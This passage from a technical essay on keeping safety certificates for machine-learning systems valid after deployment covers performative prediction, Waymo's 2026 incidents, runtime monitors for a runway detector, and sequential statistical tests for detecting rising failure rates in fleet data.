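Unlike a wet winter, relaxed drivers and sleeping riders are partly a result of the system itself. *Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues, gives this effect a mathematical form. In ordinary machine learning, a developer chooses the model settings θ that give the lowest average error on data from a fixed distribution D. The paper replaces D with D(θ), the distribution that arises once people react to the model with settings θ. For example, once loan applicants learn what a bank's credit model rewards, they change their behaviour to suit it, and the bank's old data no longer describe them.

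The usual remedy is to retrain on the new data, but people then react to the new model as well. Retraining may reach a stable point, where the model is the best one for the data it produces. Let ε measure how strongly the data shift when the model changes, β how sharply the slope of the error function can change, and γ how strongly the error curves upward around its minimum. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε is below γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. At a ratio of 0.5, for example, the distance at least halves each round. If people react too strongly, retraining may never settle. The researchers saw both outcomes in a simulation with credit data.

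A stable model can still be unsafe. Stability means only that retraining the model on the behavior it causes no longer changes it, and another model might have led people to behave in ways that cause less harm. The proof also assumes a smooth error function with a single minimum, which deep neural networks do not have.

A model's success can even make retraining harmful. Suppose a hospital model flags a patient, the doctors treat her early and she recovers. Her record pairs worrying symptoms with a good outcome, so a model trained on it will learn that such patients are safe. Vaid and colleagues simulated this in 2023 with records from about 130,000 intensive-care admissions. After a single round of retraining, their models' specificity, the share of low-risk patients they correctly did not flag, fell by 9% to 39%.

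The exposure Q in a certificate therefore depends on the version v. Tests before release measure how people behave around a system they do not yet know, but the certificate includes a claim about how they will behave once they know it. More testing before release cannot remove this difference, but a developer can reduce it by first releasing the system to a small group and following the same people for months. Chatbot users similarly change their habits as they learn what a model can do.

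### Waymo's new cities

Expanding to a new city changes many exposures at once. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), which announced driverless operation in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, presents expansion as routine and credits a "generalizable Driver" and an established playbook. In terms of the formula, this amounts to a claim that the failure rate in each condition stays the same from city to city and only the mix of conditions changes. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that the service covered 14 cities by September 2026, after it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Denver has snowy winters and Tampa has thunderstorms through much of the summer, so even a perfectly general driver would have a different average failure rate in each city.

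News reports from 2026 describe many situations that the cars handled badly. In March, a Waymo picking up a passenger blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, as the company confirmed to Axios (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). Texas officials had by then documented at least 19 cases in one school year of Waymos illegally passing stopped school buses, some while children were getting on or off (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). In Miami, a car diverted by roadworks reached the edge of its mapped area, braked hard and blocked a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes (Understanding AI, *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*).

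On the Fourth of July, more than 100,000 people watched fireworks on San Francisco's waterfront. Waymo's robotaxis then blocked intersections and held some people up for over three hours (Small, 2026, *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*). At least two cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one caught fire. Waymo's November recalls concerned both the closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic by hand (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

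None of this proves that the cars became worse. The fleet had quintupled to nearly 4,000 cars, so there would be five times as many incidents even if each car drove as far as before and failed at the same rate. A larger fleet also encounters rare conditions more often. If a condition occurs once every 10 million miles, a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week encounters it about every five weeks, and a fleet five times as large encounters it about every week. Press reports count incidents but seldom include the mileage needed to calculate a failure rate.

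Some of these moments, which Waymo calls "edge cases", meaning situations so unusual that nobody prepared the car for them, are predictable or common. People set off fireworks every Fourth of July, school buses return every autumn, and big cities have ambulances on the road every day. In a July letter to the industry, a federal regulator wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", as Small reports. If the cars handle these scenes badly, little in the world has changed, and the original evidence for approval was too thin for a condition that the domain always included.

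Waymo says that its cars cause 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. This figure is consistent with the incidents, because a blocked ambulance is not a crash. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that similarly found lower risks of the familiar kind but new problems for emergency crews. Whether an approval still holds can therefore depend on its definition of failure. These failures also come in clusters, which an average per mile does not show. TTNews reports that after a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, more than 60 stalled Waymos had to be moved, and some had blocked first responders.

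### Do users belong in the domain definition?

SAE's definition of an operational design domain does not mention driver attentiveness, and SAE deals with the roles of drivers and passengers separately. There is a good case for adding users to the definition, because when a system relies on a human supervisor, a driver looking at a phone affects the crash rate at least as much as rain does. Medicine already includes users to some extent, since a device's approved use can specify that only trained staff may operate it.

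Users may also be the ones who enforce the domain's other limits, and a limit on road type achieves little if the driver can ignore it. Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall* covers an earlier stage of the Autopilot investigation, in which NHTSA reviewed 106 crashes. In about half, the driver appeared not to have responded adequately. In about a quarter, the main factor seemed to be that the driver was using Autopilot where Tesla warns of limitations, such as off limited-access highways or in rain and snow.

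The argument against such a definition is that a company could use it to shed responsibility. If the domain includes only attentive drivers, every crash with an inattentive driver falls outside it. In the example of the improved system, the certificate could be based on the low crash rate of drivers who watch the road, even though actual crashes went up. NHTSA took the opposite view on Autopilot, holding that a driver's misuse does not rule out a defect in the vehicle. The definition makes even less sense for a robotaxi, because the service is meant for people like a tired passenger going home at night, and falling asleep can hardly put the ride outside the domain.

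The rule for puddles is a reasonable way to decide, since a limit is useful at runtime only if the system can measure it. If a car has a camera that reliably tracks the driver's eyes and a safe response for when the driver looks away, the developer can make "driver watching the road" a condition of the car's domain. If either is missing, inattention belongs in the exposure assumptions, at the rate found among ordinary owners after months of use. The developer then has to show that the system stays below its failure bound with those drivers.

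## Runtime monitors that check each input

A runtime monitor is a component that checks something while the system is running and can reject an output or trigger a fallback. One example is a camera that tracks a driver's eyes. Monitors can support a certificate by keeping the system inside its certified domain and by intercepting some of the model's mistakes before the vehicle acts on them.

Engineers use three kinds of monitor. A domain monitor compares operating conditions, such as speed or rain, with their stated limits. An input monitor measures how closely an input resembles the model's training data. A model monitor checks for signs that this version of the model is failing on this input, usually in the model's internal values or output.

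*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) proposed this division, which sorts monitors by the data they read, and tried all three kinds on one aviation task, finding the runway in a picture taken from a landing aircraft. Many published "out-of-distribution" detectors read a network's internal values, so Dario and colleagues class them as model monitors. An alarm from one of these detectors could mean either that the image is unusual or that the network has misread an ordinary one.

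### Three overlapping sets

The operating domain, the training data and the model scope each pick out a different set of inputs. Imagine a landing aid designed for clear daylight and the last 3 nautical miles of an approach. Any image it receives is inside or outside each set, which makes eight regions:

| Image | In the domain | Like the training data | Model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon approach to a well-marked runway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
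| Similar approach, but the model picks a parallel taxiway | Yes | Yes | No |
| Desert runway, when all the training runways lay among green fields | Yes | No | Yes |
| Runway on a salt flat, which the model overlooks | Yes | No | No |
| View from 4 nautical miles, a distance that some training images include | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same distance, but the model misses the tiny runway | No | Yes | No |
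| Light fog, never in the training images | No | No | Yes |
| Thick fog that hides the runway from the model | No | No | No |

A perfect domain monitor would reject the four images from outside the domain, a perfect input monitor would reject the four unfamiliar ones, and a perfect model monitor would reject the four that the model gets wrong. Only the model monitor can catch the taxiway mistake, because the conditions are permitted and the image looks ordinary. An input monitor would reject the desert runway image even though the model's answer is correct.

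Dario and colleagues describe a simpler arrangement, in which the training data and the model scope both lie inside the domain. Developers are supposed to collect training data that match the domain, and nobody is supposed to give the model images from outside it. But of the 12,212 training images in LARD, the public collection of runway images they used, only 7,868 (64%) lay inside the domain they had written down. They removed the rest before training.

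### Checking position and attitude

The written domain for the runway detector has four requirements. The runway has distinctive markings, it is fully visible, the weather is clear daylight, and the aircraft is inside the "landing cone" of exactly one runway. Six ranges define the cone:

| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
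| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

The domain monitor takes the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and its attitude from motion sensors, compares all six values with the table, and rejects the image if any is out of range. The experiment used values stored with each image instead of live sensor readings. This kind of monitor is the easiest to certify because an inspector can check its rules line by line. Flight tests described in *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* (2023) suggest that monitoring the domain can improve performance as well as safety.

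This monitor covers only one of the four requirements. LARD has no weather records, so a foggy image passes the check as long as the aircraft is in the right place.

### Checking the image itself

For the input monitor, Dario and colleagues adapted a method from Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, who work on future air taxis. It reduces each image to four numbers: brightness, saturation (how strong the colours are), entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. The procedure is short:

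1. Compute the four numbers for every training image.
2. Fit a smooth curve, a beta distribution, to the values of each property.
3. Cut off the extreme ends of each curve, for example at 1%.
4. In operation, compute the same four numbers for each new image and reject it if any of them falls in a cut-off end.

The monitor can catch a badly blurred image because it has too few edges, and an overexposed one because it is too bright. But it checks each property separately, so it has the same weakness as a domain written as a list of ranges. An image with normal brightness and normal saturation passes even if no training image had that combination of values. The monitor also doesn't check content, so a picture of a car park passes if its four measurements are normal.

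### Checking the model's internal values

The model monitor draws boxes around the internal values that accompany correct answers. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling introduced this technique, box abstraction, in *Outside the Box* (2019). A layer of a neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. The runway monitor uses the last layer before the output, and engineers build it as follows:

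1. Run the finished model on its training images and record the layer's values for each detection.
2. Discard the values from wrong detections.
3. Group the remaining points into clusters.
4. Draw the tightest box around each cluster by recording the smallest and largest value in every dimension.
5. In operation, accept a detection if its values fall inside any of the boxes, and reject it otherwise.

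*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) includes a small example with two neurons. Four correct predictions have the values (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71). They form two clusters, and each cluster gets the smallest box that contains its points. The second box, for example, runs from 0.69 to 0.79 in one dimension and from 0.61 to 0.71 in the other. The monitor accepts a new prediction at (0.75, 0.62), which is inside the second box, and rejects one at (0.33, 0.32), which is outside both.

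A single box around all four points would have accepted (0.33, 0.32), although the example's two wrong predictions lie on either side of that point. The paper's method also draws boxes around wrong predictions, so it can detect values that resemble known mistakes.

### The runway experiment

After removing the images outside the domain, Dario and colleagues trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 images of five other runways. They split the images by runway because pictures of the same runway are so alike that having them in both sets would have made the validation too easy. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways, including some images from outside the domain.

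A detection counted as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true rectangles was at least 70% of the area they covered together, rather than the usual 50%. The model was wrong about an image if it missed the runway or marked something else as one. By this standard, it erred on 20.2% of the test images.

Three numbers describe a monitor's effect, each as a share of all images. *Safety gain* (SG) is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor rejects. *Residual hazard* (RH) is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor accepts. *Availability cost* (AC) is the share that the model gets right but the monitor rejects anyway. The monitor accepts 1 − SG − AC of the images, so the error rate among accepted images is

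E = RH / (1 − SG − AC).

The last column of the table applies this formula to the published results.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Domain + input | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
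| Domain + model | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Input + model | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, the system caught errors on 9.7% of the images and missed them on 10.5%. The monitors cut undetected errors by almost half, but they also rejected about 39% of the images on which the detector was right, or 31.1% of all images. They accepted 59.2% of the images, and the detector was wrong on about 17.7% of those (0.105/0.592).

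Random rejection would leave an error rate of 20.2% among the accepted images, however many it rejected. The three monitors rejected two images in five and lowered this rate to 17.7%. They caught errors on 9.7% of all images, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on 8.2%.

Most of this modest improvement came from the model monitor. About 38% of the images it rejected were errors, nearly twice the overall rate of 20.2%. About 22% of the images rejected by the domain and input monitors were errors, close enough to the overall rate that the difference could be chance. Adding these two monitors to the model monitor lowered the error rate among accepted images from 18.1% to 17.7% but made the loss of availability almost five times as large.

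Dario and colleagues take the monitors' combined safety gain of 9.7% as a sign that they complement each other, because it is close to the 12.7% sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence, because three monitors that rejected images at random, at the same rates, would come even closer to their sum (8.6% combined, against a sum of 10.1%). Dario and colleagues also conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical systems.

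These numbers are a little unfair to the domain monitor because its main purpose is to enforce the limits of the certificate. It has to reject any image from outside those limits, even if the model would have been right. The detector was right on about 78% of the images this monitor rejected, although it was trained only on images from inside the cone. A developer could take that as a reason to test a wider cone, but not to switch off the monitor.

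The box monitor also has a blind spot. It checks the values attached to each detection, so it has nothing to check when the detector finds no runway at all. Of the detector's detections, 86.9% were right, and it found 78.1% of the runways. Together these figures imply about 0.9 detections per image, so on roughly a tenth of the images the detector found nothing. Every test image contained a runway, which makes each of these an error, and the box monitor must have accepted most of them, since it caught errors on only 4.0% of the images. A rule that rejects every image without a detection would have caught about as many errors as all three monitors together, and it would have rejected no correct ones. (The published figures only roughly agree with each other. If the detector found 78.1% of the runways, it erred on at least 21.9% of the images, not 20.2%.)

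The experiment also treats each image separately, whereas a real approach produces a stream of them. If false alarms are scattered, the aircraft can wait a moment for the next image. If the landscape's appearance triggers the alarms, the monitor may reject every image in the approach, and the aircraft then needs another way to land.

### Fog, blur and noise

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues damaged the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. They left the position and attitude data unchanged, so the domain monitor could not react to the damage. The table shows some of the results, again as shares of all images.

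| Damage | Model wrong | Input monitor: errors caught | Input monitor: correct images rejected | Model monitor: errors caught | Model monitor: correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, small | 28.1% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Brightness, large | 60.5% | 60.5% | 39.5% | 20.4% | 9.8% |
| Defocus blur, small | 24.6% | 7.3% | 26.7% | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 42.1% | 57.9% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
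| Fog, large | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Gaussian noise, medium | 60.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 3.7% | 14.6% |

The input monitor does far better here than on normal images, but it often rejects nearly every image. With medium noise it caught every error by rejecting every image. In six of the fifteen tests it rejected at least 99.8% of the images, which amounts to switching the system off. That is reasonable when the detector is wrong 60% of the time. It is harder to justify in heavy fog, where the detector was right on 71% of the images and the monitor rejected 95%. However, the written domain excludes fog, so the input monitor was rejecting out-of-domain images that the domain monitor could not identify without weather data.

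The monitor largely failed to detect frosted blur. At medium severity it rejected about 19% of the images, the same share as for unblurred images, even though the detector's error rate had nearly doubled. The error rate on the images it accepted was about 41%, slightly worse than with no monitor. Evidently this kind of blur causes detection errors without changing any of the four numbers much.

The model monitor did even worse on noise. At medium severity, the detector was wrong on 69% of the images the monitor accepted, compared with 60% without the monitor. This is probably because noise makes the detector find nothing, which leaves the monitor with no values to reject. Dario and colleagues recommend running the input monitor first to filter out obviously damaged images, and leaving the finer decisions to the model monitor.

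They also argue that a high rejection rate on damaged images is acceptable because such images are rare. That may well be true, but the input monitor also rejects many normal images. If it cuts 1% off each end of each curve, it should reject at most about 8% of the training images, yet it rejected 19% of the ordinary test images. New runways apparently look different enough from the old ones to cause frequent false alarms. Leest and colleagues call the usual consequence alert fatigue, in which engineers receive so many alarms about harmless changes that they struggle to pick out the real failures. Individual alarms may still be useful when pooled across a fleet.

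### Why unfamiliar inputs are a poor guide to errors

Engineers monitor how unfamiliar inputs are largely because they often can't check whether outputs are correct while the system is running. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note that true labels are often unavailable at runtime, so changes in the data serve as a proxy for performance.

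*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that an input's unfamiliarity is a poor proxy for model error. One reason they give is that nobody has defined "unfamiliar" precisely. In one of their examples, a network classifies 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 80.4% when they brighten the images by a factor of 2, to 55.2% at a factor of 3, and to 37.9% at a factor of 4. Any line between familiar and unfamiliar images along this scale is arbitrary.

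They then tested how much a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would help. Since they had built the test sets themselves, they knew which images were unfamiliar and could simulate such a detector. They tried it on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, with two networks each. Some sets contained objects that the network had no category for, and others contained altered images or images that an attacker had manipulated. Even with entirely new objects, which the network cannot classify correctly, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also makes mistakes on familiar images. With altered and manipulated images, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

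A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs would probably catch a much smaller share of errors in ordinary use than on a test set designed to contain such inputs, because they are rarer in ordinary use. Suppose a network errs on 6.3% of familiar images and on every image of a new object. If half of all images show new objects, a perfect detector of new objects catches 94% of the errors. If only 1% do, it catches about 14%, because the other 86% are mistakes on familiar images.

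Guérin and colleagues therefore want developers to evaluate a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones. Developers can check this on a labelled test set, even though the correct answers may be missing on the road. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard. The choice of standard affects which monitor a developer would choose. When Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, the box method clearly caught the largest share of actual errors, but it had no such advantage when they scored the monitors on spotting unfamiliar images.

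For the same reason, the runway monitor discards wrong detections before drawing its boxes. One of the networks in the study misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but these tend to be outliers, and a box that includes them becomes much larger. Removing such images takes almost no extra work and raised the share of errors caught slightly, from 75% to 77% on average, while the share of rejections that were justified stayed at about 68%.

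### Learning the domain from the model's failures

The domain monitor for the runway detector enforces limits that people wrote before anyone had tested the model. Engineers can also work backwards by finding where the system fails and then describing those conditions in terms the vehicle can measure. This works even for a black box, a model whose weights and training data the engineers don't know.

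Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, built a runtime monitor for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing neural network that helps an aircraft taxi along a runway. TaxiNet uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a controller steers accordingly. The team ran 500 simulations with varying weather, times of day and starting positions. For each moment, they recorded whether the aircraft stayed within 2.5 metres of the centreline over a short period starting five time steps later, so that an alarm would leave time to react. They then trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the conditions, to predict this outcome, penalising missed dangers more heavily than false alarms.

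The first monitor, which used only the weather, the time and the starting position, raised most of its alarms between noon and 6 p.m. in clear weather. The aircraft's own shadow was causing the network to make errors, and the alarms largely stopped under thick cloud. Someone drafting a domain by hand would probably not exclude sunny afternoons.

But the aircraft still left the runway in many simulations, usually near the markers 1,000 feet along it, where black skid marks covered the centreline. The first monitor could not predict this because its inputs did not include skid marks. The team added them and trained a second monitor, which raised an alarm after ten time steps on a marked stretch and returned control to TaxiNet once the aircraft had passed it. The position of every skid mark is known in a simulator, but a real aircraft would need an up-to-date map or a second vision system that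 the marks do not confuse.

In a 2022 workshop paper, *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, Torfah and Seshia turned this into a general method. They define the operational design domain as the conditions under which using the learned components does not endanger the system, whereas SAE's definition describes what the designers intended. Their monitor predicts from a sequence of recent observations whether the system is about to leave the domain. They improve the monitor with counterexamples, which are cases it predicted wrongly.

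The method may not scale easily to complex scenarios. In a bachelor's thesis, *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, Cluitmans (2025) tested a version of it on simulated cars that had to avoid a parked car. In the simplest scenario, the monitor allowed very few collisions and its alarm rate was stable. In more complex scenarios, it raised far more alarms than there were collisions to prevent. Cluitmans attributes this to overfitting and suggests that complex scenarios need a more powerful model than a decision tree, which would also be harder to inspect.

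### A better score on an easier test

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) report a much more impressive result for a newer model monitor in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. They start from European Union Aviation Safety Agency guidance on monitoring a model's input, its output and its internal picture of the situation, and argue that good methods for monitoring the last of these are still lacking.

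One runtime monitor checks the images given to a model that locates the four corners of a runway. The model's internal values were broken down into 512 recurring patterns, some of which correspond to things a person can recognize, such as runway edges or threshold markings. Patterns that appeared about equally often in images from two simulators and two satellite collections were treated as content, and the rest as style, such as the colours typical of one source. The monitor accepts an image only if enough of the relevant patterns are active. It needs just 34 of the 512, and 78% of those are content.

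The monitor reaches an AUROC of 0.96, which means it correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of acceptable and unacceptable images 96% of the time. But the unacceptable images were crops that left out all four runway corners. The monitor therefore detects whether a runway is in the picture, which is much easier than telling whether the model has located it accurately. Valentin and colleagues say errors above two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres, and their model's median error was 1.9 pixels. Close to half of the images the test counts as acceptable may therefore have led to errors of about that size.

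The team also trained a version of the model from scratch, without the general image training that the main version received first. This version relied on content almost as heavily (80% against 82%), but its median error was 3.2 pixels, so a model can use the right features and still be inaccurate. The monitor would be useful for rejecting images with no runway, but a failure bound would also need evidence about errors.

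### Rebuilding the monitor after an update

A box monitor is a list of numbers measured on one set of weights. When the weights change, the same image produces different internal values, so the old boxes may no longer contain the correct values.

In the two-neuron example, an update could swap the two neurons, along with all their connections, without changing the network's outputs for any input. But a prediction whose internal values used to be (0.75, 0.62) would now have the values (0.62, 0.75), which are outside both boxes, so the monitor would reject a correct answer that it used to accept. Real retraining changes the values less neatly. In the last layer, each number has a fixed role, so this kind of swap can't happen, but a more confident version of the model may produce values that are too large for the boxes.

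The opposite mistake, accepting the new version's errors, is more dangerous. It happens when those errors produce values inside the old boxes. Translating the old boxes into the new coordinates would not be enough to prevent this, because the new version makes errors on different inputs. Guérin and colleagues define the model scope for one particular network, so new weights usually change both the scope and the ideal monitor.

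How much work an update causes depends on what the monitor was built from:

| Monitor | Built from | After a model update |
|---|---|---|
| Range checks on position and attitude | The written domain | Keep them unless the domain changes |
| Limits on brightness, saturation, entropy and edges | The training images | Recalculate them if the training images change |
| Boxes around internal values | The weights and the training images | Rebuild them every time |
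| Decision tree for TaxiNet | The old version's failures in simulation | Run the simulations again and retrain it |

Rebuilding the boxes takes little effort. For the runway detector, the developer runs 6,410 labelled images through the new version, discards the wrong detections and draws the boxes again. The developer then has to measure the safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost again on separate test images, because the old figures were measured on the old model and monitor together. If the certificate's failure bound relies on the monitor to catch some errors, the developer also needs the new figures to support that bound, even when the model alone has improved.

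The TaxiNet monitor is the easiest to overlook after an update, because it doesn't read the network's internal values and keeps running normally. In earlier work, researchers retrained TaxiNet on images from clear afternoons, which fixed its problem with shadows. A monitor trained on the old version's failures would keep taking control from the new version on every sunny afternoon, and it would not be trained to detect any new weakness that the retraining introduced.

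## Detecting from fleet records that the approved risk level no longer holds

A monitor that checks one input at a time cannot show that a failure rate has risen, because a rate is a property of many trips. In the earlier example of a wet winter, even a perfect input monitor would accept every rainy mile as familiar, although the overall rate rose from 1.95 to 4.8 failures per million miles. A single failure proves little either, since the certificate allows some. To find out whether the rate is higher than the certificate allows, someone has to add up failures and miles across the fleet.

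Pooled records can reveal some changes before any extra failures occur. The certificate in that example depended on a limit on the share of miles driven in heavy rain, and a company that logs the weather on every trip can check that share each week. But this check misses changes in the failure rate within a condition, which the company can detect only by counting failures.

### Safety performance indicators

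UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to tie such measurements to the safety case through safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. A breach of the threshold shows that the claim is false. "Camera 1 misses 1% of pedestrians" is not yet an indicator, because it doesn't specify how many misses the car can tolerate when its other sensors are working. A measure of how smoothly the car corners isn't one either, unless a safety claim depends on it.

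A claim can be false while its indicator is still met, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. Suppose the claim is that the car stops for water it cannot safely cross, and the indicator is that no car gets stuck. A car that drives into such water and gets through by luck violates the claim without breaching the indicator.

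The standard distinguishes lagging indicators, such as collisions, from leading ones, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, which are meant to give warning before anyone is hurt. Developers must not rely on lagging indicators alone. They must also record which configuration of the system produced each measurement, because a bad release could go unnoticed if its figures were pooled with those of a good one.

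If the threshold is zero, as with stuck cars, one event breaches it. But many claims are about rates. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) note in *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* that ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, allows acceptance criteria such as one event per so many kilometres. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million km, which the company can judge only from the whole fleet's history. Even when the claim is true, a fleet that has driven 10 million km has about a 10% chance of at least one incident and about a 0.5% chance of two or more. The threshold has to allow for such chance incidents and for the company checking the count repeatedly.

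### Why repeated significance tests raise false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the analyst decides in advance how much data to collect and looks only once. A company that tests each month's crashes separately has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year.

Testing the running total instead of separate months slows this build-up but does not stop it. Farran (2026) explains in *When Your Model Stops Working* that anyone who keeps applying such a test to an endless stream of data will eventually get a false alarm, even if the model is stable. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated the effect with a standard confidence bound set to be wrong 10% of the time. Its error rate stayed within 10% when they checked it once, but quickly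 exceeded that when they rechecked it as data arrived. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of the AI judges that companies use to grade language models, a common rolling test raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

An analyst can divide the 5% among all the planned looks, but each look then needs much stronger evidence, so the test detects real changes more slowly.

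### A test that allows constant checking

A better approach compares two explanations of the same record. Let λ₀ be the approved rate of events per million miles, λ₁ the higher rate that the company wants to detect, and N the number of events in T million miles. If events occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of N events is e^(−λT)(λT)^N / N!. Dividing this probability at rate λ₁ by the same probability at rate λ₀ gives the likelihood ratio:

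L = (λ₁/λ₀)^N × e^(−(λ₁ − λ₀)T).

L starts at 1. Every event multiplies it by λ₁/λ₀, and every mile without an event shrinks it slightly. The company raises an alarm when L reaches 20.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 1 in 20. To see why, suppose the true rate is λ₀ and the fleet drives a short further distance dT. The distance shrinks L by a fraction (λ₁ − λ₀)dT. With probability λ₀dT there is an event, which raises L by a fraction λ₁/λ₀ − 1, so the expected gain is also (λ₁ − λ₀)dT. The two cancel, so L behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts a fair game with $1. If more than 1 in 20 such gamblers could reach $20 and stop, their average wealth would exceed $1, which is impossible in a fair game. This result, Ville's inequality, holds however often or long the company looks, and also if the true rate is below λ₀.

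If the rate has risen to λ₁, ln L grows on average by λ₁ ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀) per million miles. The average distance to an alarm is ln 20 (about 3.0) divided by this growth.

| | Failures in the wet winter | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Approved rate | 1.95 per million miles | 1 per 100 million miles |
| Raised rate | 4.8 per million miles | 2 per 100 million miles |
| Each event multiplies L by | 2.46 | 2 |
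| Average growth of ln L | 1.47 per million miles | 0.386 per 100 million miles |
| Average distance to an alarm | 2 million miles | 780 million miles |
| Events by then | About 10 | About 16 |

(The true distances are about a tenth longer, because the last event usually carries L somewhat past 20.)

A fleet that drives 10 million miles a week would detect the rise in failures in less than two days. It would take about a year and a half to detect the doubled death rate, and about eight more people would die in that time than at the approved rate.

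### Choices that change the answer

The alarm in the first case shows that the rate has risen above 1.95, but the certified limit is 3. To show that the rate has exceeded that limit, the company has to set λ₀ to 3, and detection then takes about 6.6 million miles on average. If the limit applies to the yearly average, the company also has to allow for rainy months, when the rate can exceed 3 without violating the certificate.

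The test can also miss a rise smaller than the one it was designed for. With λ₁ set to 4.8, L tends to shrink at any true rate below about 3.16, so if the rate rose by half, to 3, the company would probably never get an alarm. It can avoid this by averaging several versions of L with different values of λ₁, since the average is also a fair game.

The figures in the table assume that the rate had already risen when counting began. After 10 million miles at the approved rate, L has typically fallen to about 1/56,000. If the rate then rises to 4.8, L takes about 7.4 million miles to get back to 1. A classical method, CUSUM, avoids this delay by resetting L to 1 whenever it falls below 1. But the resets give the gambler free money, so a false alarm becomes certain in the long run, and the company can control only the average time between false alarms.

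Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a similar scheme that starts a new test with every observation. If each test has a false-alarm chance of δ, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1/δ observations. At δ = 5%, the guaranteed average wait is only 20 observations, so this scheme needs a much stricter threshold. A company could instead restart the test every January and accept at most a 5% chance of a false alarm each year. That works for common failures, but in a fleet driving 520 million miles a year, the test would miss a doubled death rate more often than not.

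Clustered events break the assumption of independence. In the first case, four simultaneous failures are enough to raise L from 1 to above 20, and the San Francisco blackout stalled more than 60 cars. The company should count a blackout as one event and track its size separately.

Leest and colleagues warn that failures often affect only a small part of the inputs and disappear in an overall average. Suppose the failure rate in heavy rain doubles from 20 to 40 per million miles while rain stays at 5% of the driving. A test on all miles detects this after about 13.5 million miles of total driving, and a test on only the rainy miles detects it after about 7.8 million. But a company that watches ten conditions at once has to raise each threshold from 20 to 200 to keep the same overall false-alarm limit. The test on rainy miles then needs 13.7 million miles of total driving, slightly more than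 the test on all miles. It is therefore better to test a few conditions that are known to be dangerous than to test every one.

### Tracking a deployed model's errors

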